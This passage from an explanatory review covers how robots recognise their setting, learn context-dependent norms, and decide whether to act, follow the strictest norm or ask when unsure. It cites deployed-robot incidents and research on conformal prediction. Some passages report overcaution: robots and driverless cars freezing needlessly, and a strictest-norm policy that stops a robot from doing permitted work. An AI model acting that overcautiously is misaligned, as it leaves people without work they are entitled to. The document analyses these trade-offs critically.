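Of the ten permissions with survey data, the unsure agent's interval misses the true rate for six. Three of these misses are 0.03 or less. The three large misses, for talking in each room and for walking in the library, occur where the two rooms' norms differ sharply.

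The false confidence comes from counting observations twice. Every observation narrows an interval, and those near the threshold narrowed the intervals for both rooms. If both agents used the same learning weights, the unsure agent's intervals are about as narrow as if each room had supplied one and a half times as many observations, even though the agent had no additional evidence. Sarathy and colleagues could have prevented this by dividing each observation between the rooms in shares that add up to 1, although the boardroom's norms would still have affected what the agent learned about the library's.

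To make the size of the leak easier to see, we can convert each interval into a single estimate by dividing the support for the norm by all the committed support. For the library, the unsure agent's estimates are 0.72 for talking and 0.58 for walking. An agent that pooled equal numbers of answers from both rooms would get about 0.71 and 0.62, so the unsure agent hardly kept the library separate from the boardroom. Its boardroom estimates are better, at 0.88 and 0.42, which match a mix with about one fifth library answers.

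This difference probably comes from the order of events. The algorithm gives recent observations more weight, and the confusing ones near the threshold came last for the library but first for the boardroom. An agent that walked the other way would presumably have learned the boardroom's norms worse. If the unsure agent acted on these estimates and followed the majority, it would choose wrongly in one of the four cases of talking and walking, by talking in the library.

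The unsure agent also learned norms for which it had no real data. For drinking in the library, it reached an interval of [0.29, 0.89] from boardroom data, while the reliable agent stayed at [0, 1]. For using computers in the library, the unsure agent's interval became wider than the reliable agent's, perhaps because the boardroom data had no answers about computers and missing answers weaken earlier evidence.

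Sarathy and colleagues expected an agent that is unsure of its context to be less certain about its norms, but they also expected the double counting to narrow its intervals. These expectations conflict, and the intervals narrowed for all eight permissions with data from both rooms.

They suggest that such an agent could compare its intervals with survey results and then correct its norms or improve its context recognition. This would work for the library, but not for a room that no survey covers. Comparing intervals with another robot might not help either. Under one of their proposed tests, two agents agree if their intervals overlap. The reliable agent's and the unsure agent's intervals for talking in the library overlap between 0.57 and 0.64, so the two would count as agreeing.

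The published intervals come from single runs, so another run could give somewhat different numbers. The researchers also set the agent's uncertainty by hand, while a real robot's would depend on its sensors. But the mechanism doesn't depend on these details. If a robot misreads a room while acting, the mistake ends when it leaves, but if it misreads the room while learning, it stores the mistake and repeats it on later visits, even if it now recognizes the room perfectly.

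### How robots misread rooms

Current models name ordinary rooms fairly well when they get a complete view. *DeCoNav* (2026), a study of robots that navigate together, labeled 2,469 rooms from panoramic images and compared the labels with ones that people had verified:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 64.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 85.0% |
| GPT | 88.5% |
| Majority vote of all three | 92.1% |

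The overall score for the keyword rules doesn't show how unevenly they performed. They identified only 36.1 percent of the corridors and 19.3 percent of the dining rooms. For a robot that has to keep corridors clear, the corridor figure matters much more than the overall score.

At 92.1 percent accuracy, about 195 rooms still get the wrong label. If mistakes were independent, a robot passing through five rooms per trip would mislabel at least one on about a third of its trips. In a real building, the same unusual room would probably cause the same mistake every day, so the errors would mostly affect the people in that room. Ayub and Wagner's Pepper robot, with 80 percent accuracy, would make mistakes more often.

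*DeCoNav*'s models also judged a panorama of the whole room at once, while a robot coming through a door usually gets a sequence of partial views. In the earlier *Place Categorization and Semantic Mapping on a Mobile Robot* (2015), researchers steered a robot with three different cameras through nine environments on a university campus. When the system relied on the images alone, its place labels fluctuated heavily. If each label activates a norm set, such a robot could gain permission to talk and lose it a moment later.

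Knowing which places are likely can make a robot's scene labels more stable. The 2015 system used such knowledge to lower the probability of certain types of scene. But this adjustment also makes a robot slower to accept that it has entered an unusual place, so it could more often mistake a new setting for a known one.

A robot can also mistake its setting with high confidence. Xu, Kamat and Menassa (2025), in *Seeing with Partial Certainty*, warn that vision-language models can misidentify places this way. In their test, a model had to match a description of a room to the right top-down image, and its best match was correct only about 12 percent of the time. That figure is not an estimate of how often robots name rooms correctly. The task is harder than naming a room, since each floor had about 35 rooms on average and many would fit similar descriptions, and a robot's camera doesn't look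 down from the ceiling.

Some rooms have no single correct label. *Rethinking the semantic classification of indoor places by mobile robots* (Mozos, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a kitchen table that someone uses as an office. Most robots' maps assign one label to the whole room. Mozos and colleagues instead keep the different labels a classifier gives when it views the room from different angles, so one part of a living room can count as an office and another as a storage room. In simulated and real homes, this helped a robot find objects that were not in their most likely place.

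The benefit is less clear for norms. A robot searching for keys loses little by checking both the "kitchen" and the "office," but a robot can't run the blender and keep quiet for a video call at the same time. The robot should also label the table an office only while someone is working there, which requires it to recognize the activity as well as the furniture.

Mozos and colleagues make a distinction that fits the cost expression well. They call some confusions compatible, because a kitchen can also be an office, and others incompatible, because a corridor can't be a toilet. They propose to study this difference further. A norm-following robot would need a slightly different distinction, since two places can be compatible in use and still have very different norms.

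Recognition errors can greatly affect a robot's later conclusions. Huber and colleagues found that their system became much worse at inferring ownership when it confused people's identities. Mistakes about rooms could similarly affect conclusions about norms, although the two kinds of error are not directly comparable. They could also make people trust the robot less. A bystander usually can't tell whether a robot interrupted a meeting because it mistook the setting or because it has no norm against interrupting, and may think the robot is rude either way.

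### Robots that misread the street

The best-known incidents with deployed robots happened on streets and sidewalks. Most involved something unusual happening in an ordinary type of place.

In 2022, a delivery robot made by Serve Robotics rolled under yellow police tape and through a crime scene in Los Angeles, where officers were responding to a suspected shooting at Hollywood High School. According to TechCrunch's *This robot crossed a line it shouldn't have* (2022), a human operator made the decision to cross, although the incident looks like a robot recognizing the street but not the activity there. Serve required a remote operator to monitor and assist its robots at every intersection. The operator paused at the tape, then drove on after bystanders lifted the tape and apparently waved the robot through.

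Accounts differ on what happened before that. William Gude, who filmed the scene, told Gizmodo that the robot kept trying to get around the tape until a cameraman raised it. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said that the robot had correctly stopped and would never have crossed on its own. Because an operator had already taken over at the intersection, it is hard to tell from either account what the robot's software recognized. Kashani said the company could send its robots information about police incidents, or have the software detect officers and alert the operator.

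A driverless car made a similar mistake. In most US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that is picking up children, so the car has to distinguish a bus with active signals from one that is parked. If it misses the signals, it has missed which variant of the setting it is in. On January 12, 2026, a car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, approached a bus in Austin, Texas, that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out.

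The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the event from video. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped and asked a remote worker the right question about the context: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker, in Michigan, incorrectly answered "No," and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt in a collision. The board's findings are preliminary, and it had not yet determined the probable cause.

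Five other vehicles passed the bus while it was stopped, four of them before the worker answered. A robot that learned norms from traffic that morning would have concluded that passing a loading school bus is fine.

Remote workers may not explain the other cases. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo cars and that schools in Atlanta recorded six more. One car in Austin stopped briefly, then continued while a student was crossing the street. The US road safety regulator says the defect could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then pass it. Such a car seems to respond to the right context at first but leave it too early, like a robot that switches norm sets before it reaches the door.

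Waymo updated its software in November 2025, but most of the incidents happened after that. In November 2026, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate and why the later violations happened. Lighting may be part of the problem. Waymo said it had met with the Austin district to review data on "various light patterns and conditions," according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

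In June 2026, a DoorDash delivery robot called Dot approached a house in Chandler, Arizona, while a police SWAT team was using flash-bang explosives on one of the house's windows. KYMA's *DoorDash delivery robot disrupts SWAT operation* (2026) reports that officers ordered the robot to turn around and that a DoorDash technician eventually took it away. The report gives no cause. Dot may have failed to recognize the operation, or it may have detected people and noise but had no instruction to keep away from them.

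Other robots have been too cautious. During a large power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic because the dark traffic lights confused them. Serve co-founder MJ Burk Chun told a conference covered by Fortune (2025) that one of the company's robots froze in front of a pet baby goat in Los Angeles. These cases made the news because the cars blocked a street and the goat was funny. Most needless refusals are probably too dull to report, so news coverage is a poor guide to how often robots are too cautious.

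Not every accident is a context error. In March 2026, a Serve robot crashed through the glass of a bus shelter in Chicago. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* notes that clean glass is harder to detect than a dirty surface. If that was the cause, the robot failed to detect an obstacle, and knowing it was at a bus stop would not have helped.

A humanoid robot dancing for customers at a hot pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, knocked plates and chopsticks off a table. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) repeats an employee's explanation from The Mercury News that someone had accidentally switched on a more vigorous dance. The accident could have happened even if the robot had correctly recognized that it was in a restaurant.

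## What a robot should do when it is unsure of the setting

A robot can avoid some context errors if it notices that it is unsure of the setting. Suppose it sees shelves, a long table and several people with papers, and estimates an 80 percent chance that it is in a library and a 20 percent chance that it is in a boardroom. It has a message to read aloud. It could act on the likeliest setting, weigh the norms of both settings by their probabilities, follow the strictest norm that might apply, or ask someone. The endorsement rates from Sarathy and colleagues show how the four policies differ:

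| | Talking | Walking |
|---|---|---|
| People who accept it in the library | 42% | 91% |
| People who accept it in the boardroom | 100% | 32% |
| Act on the likeliest setting | No | Yes |
| Weigh by probability | Yes | Yes |
| Follow the strictest norm | No | No |
| Ask | Depends on the answer | Depends on the answer |

The simplest policy is to act on the most likely setting. This works well when the robot is nearly certain, when mistakes do little harm, or when there is no time for anything else. But it makes the robot behave the same way at 51 percent certainty as at 99 percent.

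Weighing uses more of what the robot knows. The weighted acceptance of talking is

0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.536

so a robot that does whatever a majority accepts will talk. Yet it is probably in a library, where most people would object. The boardroom's unanimous approval outweighs the library's narrower disapproval. Weighing makes more sense for behavior that comes in degrees, such as how fast to drive, because a compromise may be tolerable in both rooms.

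Researchers have used similar weights for other problems. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), an agent gives each moral theory a credence, or degree of belief, and the credences add up to 1. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017) weights each norm by importance to settle conflicts between norms. A robot that is unsure of the setting needs both credences and importance weights, because a norm that probably doesn't apply can still matter if breaking it would be serious.

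Following the strictest norm is best when a violation could do lasting harm and holding back would do little. A robot that might be in a bathroom should not film. In the example, though, this policy rules out both talking and walking, which is stricter than either room requires. The more settings the robot considers possible, the less it is allowed to do. The policy can also lead the robot to neglect a duty. If a patient is either asleep or unconscious, the strictest prohibition requires the robot to keep quiet, but the strictest prescription requires it to call for help.

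Asking is best when someone is available who knows the answer and a question costs much less than a mistake.

### Comparing the expected costs

Suppose that a wrong remark costs 5, a wrong silence costs 1 and a question costs 0.5. If *a* is the chance that the people present accept talking, here 0.536, the expected costs are:

| | Formula | Wrong remark costs 5 | Wrong remark costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
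| Talk | (1 − *a*) × cost of a wrong remark | 2.32 | 0.46 |
| Stay silent | *a* × 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ask | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The robot should ask about the setting when a wrong remark has a penalty of 5, and talk when each mistake has a penalty of 1. These penalties are invented, and the comparison assumes that the robot makes no mistake after asking.

With the higher penalty, the robot should stay silent when *a* is below 0.5, ask when it is between 0.5 and 0.9, and talk only when it is above 0.9. It should therefore ask if the chance of a library is between about 17 and 86 percent, and stay silent if the chance is 90 percent.

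"May I talk here?" is a better question than "Is this a library?" because it is about the norm itself, so the answer settles whether the robot may speak. If the robot asks "Is this a library?" and the answer is yes, it should stay silent, but there is still a 42 percent chance that the remark would have been fine. The expected loss is then 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.42 = 0.84, which is worse than staying silent without asking.

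The result also depends on what the endorsement rate means. The calculation treats 0.42 as the chance that the people in this particular library don't mind talking. If the majority's view counts as the norm for everyone, any remark in the library is wrong. Talking then has an expected loss of 4 and silence only 0.2, so the robot should stay silent. The rate is also imprecise, because Sarathy and colleagues based it on only about 30 people's answers. If the true rate were below 0.375, silence would have a lower expected loss than asking, even under the original reading.

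### Answers that may be wrong

In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) make a similar calculation for a simulated robot arm that has failed at a task. The robot can act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair, 11 in total for a wrong one and 3 for a question. A program simulates the person and gives the true cause 80 percent of the time, a useless answer 15 percent of the time and a wrong cause 5 percent of the time.

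With these numbers, the robot should ask whenever its judgment of the setting is less than about 59 percent likely to be right. If the penalty for asking is only 1, the cutoff rises to 82 percent. If the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

If the people in the library were no more reliable than this, asking would carry a total loss of 0.72, made up of 0.5 for the question, 0.08 for useless answers (after which the robot stays silent) and 0.14 for wrong ones. Staying silent carries a loss of 0.54, so the robot should no longer ask. Real answers can be wrong, as when a remote worker told a Waymo car that a loading school bus had no active signals.

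People also don't always answer in terms that a robot understands. One model's accuracy fell from 79 to 54 percent when the program described what someone might have seen, such as an object sliding out of the gripper, instead of using the robot's listed name for the cause. Accuracy fell much less for two of the four models tested.

A robot may be able to learn more about its setting without interrupting anyone to ask. In the same study, camera images showed little about why an object had slipped from the gripper. But when six vision-language models received the arm's force readings as text, four of them did better than a model that always guessed the most common cause. A robot that is unsure of a room could likewise read the sign on the door or look from another angle before asking.

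### How a robot can tell that it is unsure

These calculations are reliable only if the 80 percent estimate is accurate. A robot's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, about 80 percent of the labels it gives with 80 percent confidence are right. Designers can check this on rooms they have labeled themselves and correct the probabilities if necessary. Pathak and Krishna corrected an image classifier's probabilities with temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. The classifier's average confidence was then 0.574, close to its accuracy of 0.545.

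The robot needs a separate check for unfamiliar scenes, because calibration on known settings doesn't help in a new one. This check could be the distance threshold that Ayub and Wagner used, or a Bayesian network's measure of the uncertainty that comes from lack of data.

Conformal prediction doesn't require calibrated probabilities. The robot keeps a set of options, and the method guarantees how often the set contains the true one. For settings and a target of 85 percent, it would work like this:

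1. Collect 400 labeled examples of rooms that the robot has not trained on.
2. For each room, compute 1 − *f*, where *f* is the robot's confidence in the true setting. A high score means that the robot gave the truth little chance.
3. Sort the scores from low to high and take the one at position 401 × 0.85, rounded up, which is the 341st. Call this score *q*.
4. In a new room, keep every setting in which the robot's confidence is at least 1 − *q*.
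5. If one setting remains, act on it. Otherwise, ask.

If the new room comes from the same mix of rooms as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The score is therefore no higher than the 341st score at least 85 percent of the time, and in those cases the set contains the true setting. If *q* is 0.85, the robot keeps every setting with at least 15 percent confidence. Both the library and the boardroom remain, so it asks. If *q* is 0.7, only the library remains, and the robot acts as if it were in a library.

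The guarantee is an average over all rooms. If boardrooms make up 5 percent of them, the robot could leave "boardroom" out of the set every time it enters one and still reach 85 percent. The method also ignores which action the robot is considering. With both settings in the set, the robot would ask before reading, even though nearly everyone accepts reading in either room. It would make more sense to ask only when the action is acceptable in some of the remaining settings but not in others.

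### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applies conformal prediction to robots that plan with language models. In its system, KnowNo, the model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option for anything not listed. Conformal prediction then narrows the options, and if more than one remains, a person chooses. For example, if someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot can ask which to use.

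The researchers tested KnowNo on a mobile robot in an office kitchen and on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences. They compared it with Simple Set, which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a cutoff, and with a robot that never asks:

| | Correct plans | Completed tasks | Tasks with a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen: KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% |
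| Kitchen: Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen: never asks | 62% | 51% | 0% |
| Sorting: KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 92% |
| Sorting: Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Sorting: never asks | 41% | 38% | 0% |

KnowNo met its targets of 85 percent correct plans in the kitchen and 75 percent in sorting. It asked fewer questions than Simple Set but still asked for help in most tasks, partly because the researchers had built ambiguity into them. With a weaker model, KnowNo asks more questions but doesn't make more mistakes. When it used GPT-3.5, which was biased toward certain answer letters, it still planned correctly in 87 percent of the kitchen scenarios but asked for help in 86 percent.

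The guarantee assumes that people answer faithfully, that the robot can carry out its plan and that the model has an accurate description of the scene. The last assumption is a serious problem for context recognition, because a robot that is unsure of the setting doesn't have an accurate description of it. Designers would have to calibrate the method on the robot's own camera images so that the calibration accounts for its perception errors.

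Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions a robot asks, which is only useful if its success rate doesn't fall too. *AmbiK* (2025) reports that, on KnowNo's own dataset, KnowNo asked in 85 percent of cases and succeeded in 79 percent. The rival methods LAP and LofreeCP asked in only about 30 percent but succeeded in less than 20 percent.

*CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) had more success by training the language model itself to leave fewer options. The training penalizes the model when its set of options contains a wrong action as well as the right one. In a simulated grid world, with a target of 95 percent, the robot asked a question at 9.7 percent of steps, compared with 12.7 percent after ordinary training. With both kinds of training, 98.7 percent of the plans were correct. Because a mission takes many steps, the robot still needed help at least once in about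 half of the missions.

In 80 missions with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the robot asked a question at 6 percent of steps, down from 11.7 percent, and 98.1 percent of its plans were correct. This is encouraging, but the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar objects and layouts. The kinds of task and the basic actions, such as turning and picking things up, also stayed the same, whereas a move from an office to a museum could change what the robot is allowed to do.

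A surgical system can flag a request as uncertain instead of guessing. *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery* (2025) tested a system with conformal prediction on 60 ambiguous requests. The system resolved 35, flagged 16 as uncertain and failed on 9.

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses the success or failure of complete task runs to set the threshold for calling an expert. Judging complete runs could suit norms well, because a robot that misreads a room on arrival may make several mistakes before it leaves.

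### Robots that are wrong but don't ask

A robot that is wrong but confident has no reason to ask for clarification. In Sarathy and colleagues' simulation, for example, the unsure agent became confident that people accept talking in the library.

Current models often act when they should ask. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested six vision-language models on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out without clarification, or at all. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39 percent of them, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, on 16.5 percent. When an instruction could refer to several objects, such as "the wooden block" on a table with several blocks, the models usually picked one and held back only 2.6 percent of the time on average. More reasoning made GPT-5.4 less likely to hold back, perhaps because it found ways around the problem.

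Prompts with explicit instructions on when to hold back and an example of each kind of problem raised Gemini Robotics-ER's score from 18.2 to 93.6 percent on a subset of 1,000 instructions. But a robot that refused everything would score 100 percent on this test, so the prompts may also have caused needless questions.

Asking a model how confident it is may not help either. One of Pathak and Krishna's two main models reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp, and the other reported 100. Three of the six models asked a question in all or nearly all cases, whether the penalty for asking was 1 or 10, while another asked in fewer than 30 percent of cases at every penalty. These were fairly small open models, and larger ones may do better. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a model's measured accuracy instead. For settings, a designer could measure how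 often a room is a library when the robot calls it one.

### Questions that break a norm

In a library, a spoken question could disturb readers as much as the robot's message would, so a cost of 0.5 is realistic only for a quiet question, such as text on a screen.

Repeated questions are also a burden. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), the penalty for interrupting someone is high just after a question and then falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when its uncertainty about the person's goal outweighs that penalty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. But entropy doesn't depend on how serious a mistake would be, so a robot that applied this rule to settings would be as ready to ask about reading as about talking.

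A clarifying question can weaken a norm by suggesting that the robot is willing to break it. In *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, Jackson and Williams (2020) showed each of 80 people one of two videos in which a man tells a Pepper robot to steal "the cash box" from an office. In one, Pepper asks whether he means the green box or the red one. In the other, it refuses to steal either because stealing is forbidden. People who saw the question rated the theft as more permissible than people who saw the refusal did, and were more likely to think that the robot considered it permissible.

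The experiment had no group that saw neither response, so it can't show whether the question weakened the norm or the refusal strengthened it. But in earlier studies that the two researchers cite, people became more accepting of a wrong action after a robot asked for clarification about it.

One proposed solution is for the robot to check every interpretation of a request before asking for clarification. If all are forbidden or impossible, the robot refuses and explains why. If only one is acceptable, it says which interpretation it is assuming and acts. If several are acceptable, it asks which one is meant and mentions only those. A robot that is unsure of the setting could similarly check an action against the norms of every setting that remains possible. If they all prohibit the action, it doesn't need to ask which setting it is in.

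### How people react to each policy

The evidence on people's reactions is mostly about robots that ask questions. Jackson and Williams's participants considered a robot that refused more intelligent than one that asked, and its response more appropriate. That is a good reason for a robot to check norms before asking, but not to avoid questions altogether, since the theft at issue would be wrong in a library or a boardroom. When the action is harmless, people may welcome questions. Participants in the study by Cakmak and colleagues considered a robot learner more intelligent when it asked them.

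How a robot asks may matter too. In an experiment in *ProCompNav* (2026), people can do other work until a robot interrupts with three yes-or-no questions about an object it is looking for. They then choose which of two ways of asking felt more comfortable. The experiment measures the burden of a question more realistically than a video does, but it doesn't compare asking with acting on a guess.

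*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (2025) suggests that people can be forgiving of robots that act and make mistakes. In its experiment with 80 participants, 81 percent of those with an attentive and competent robot expressed strong emotional trust in it, as did 79 percent of those with an attentive but less competent one. The experiment varied the robot's competence, not whether it followed norms, so people may be less forgiving of a robot that breaks a norm, such as by talking in a library.

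None of these experiments had people judge a robot that weighs norms or one that always follows the strictest norm. Bystanders usually see only what a robot does, so they would probably judge the weighing by its results. A robot that always follows the strictest norm might seem considerate at first but useless after an hour, and a short video would not show that change.
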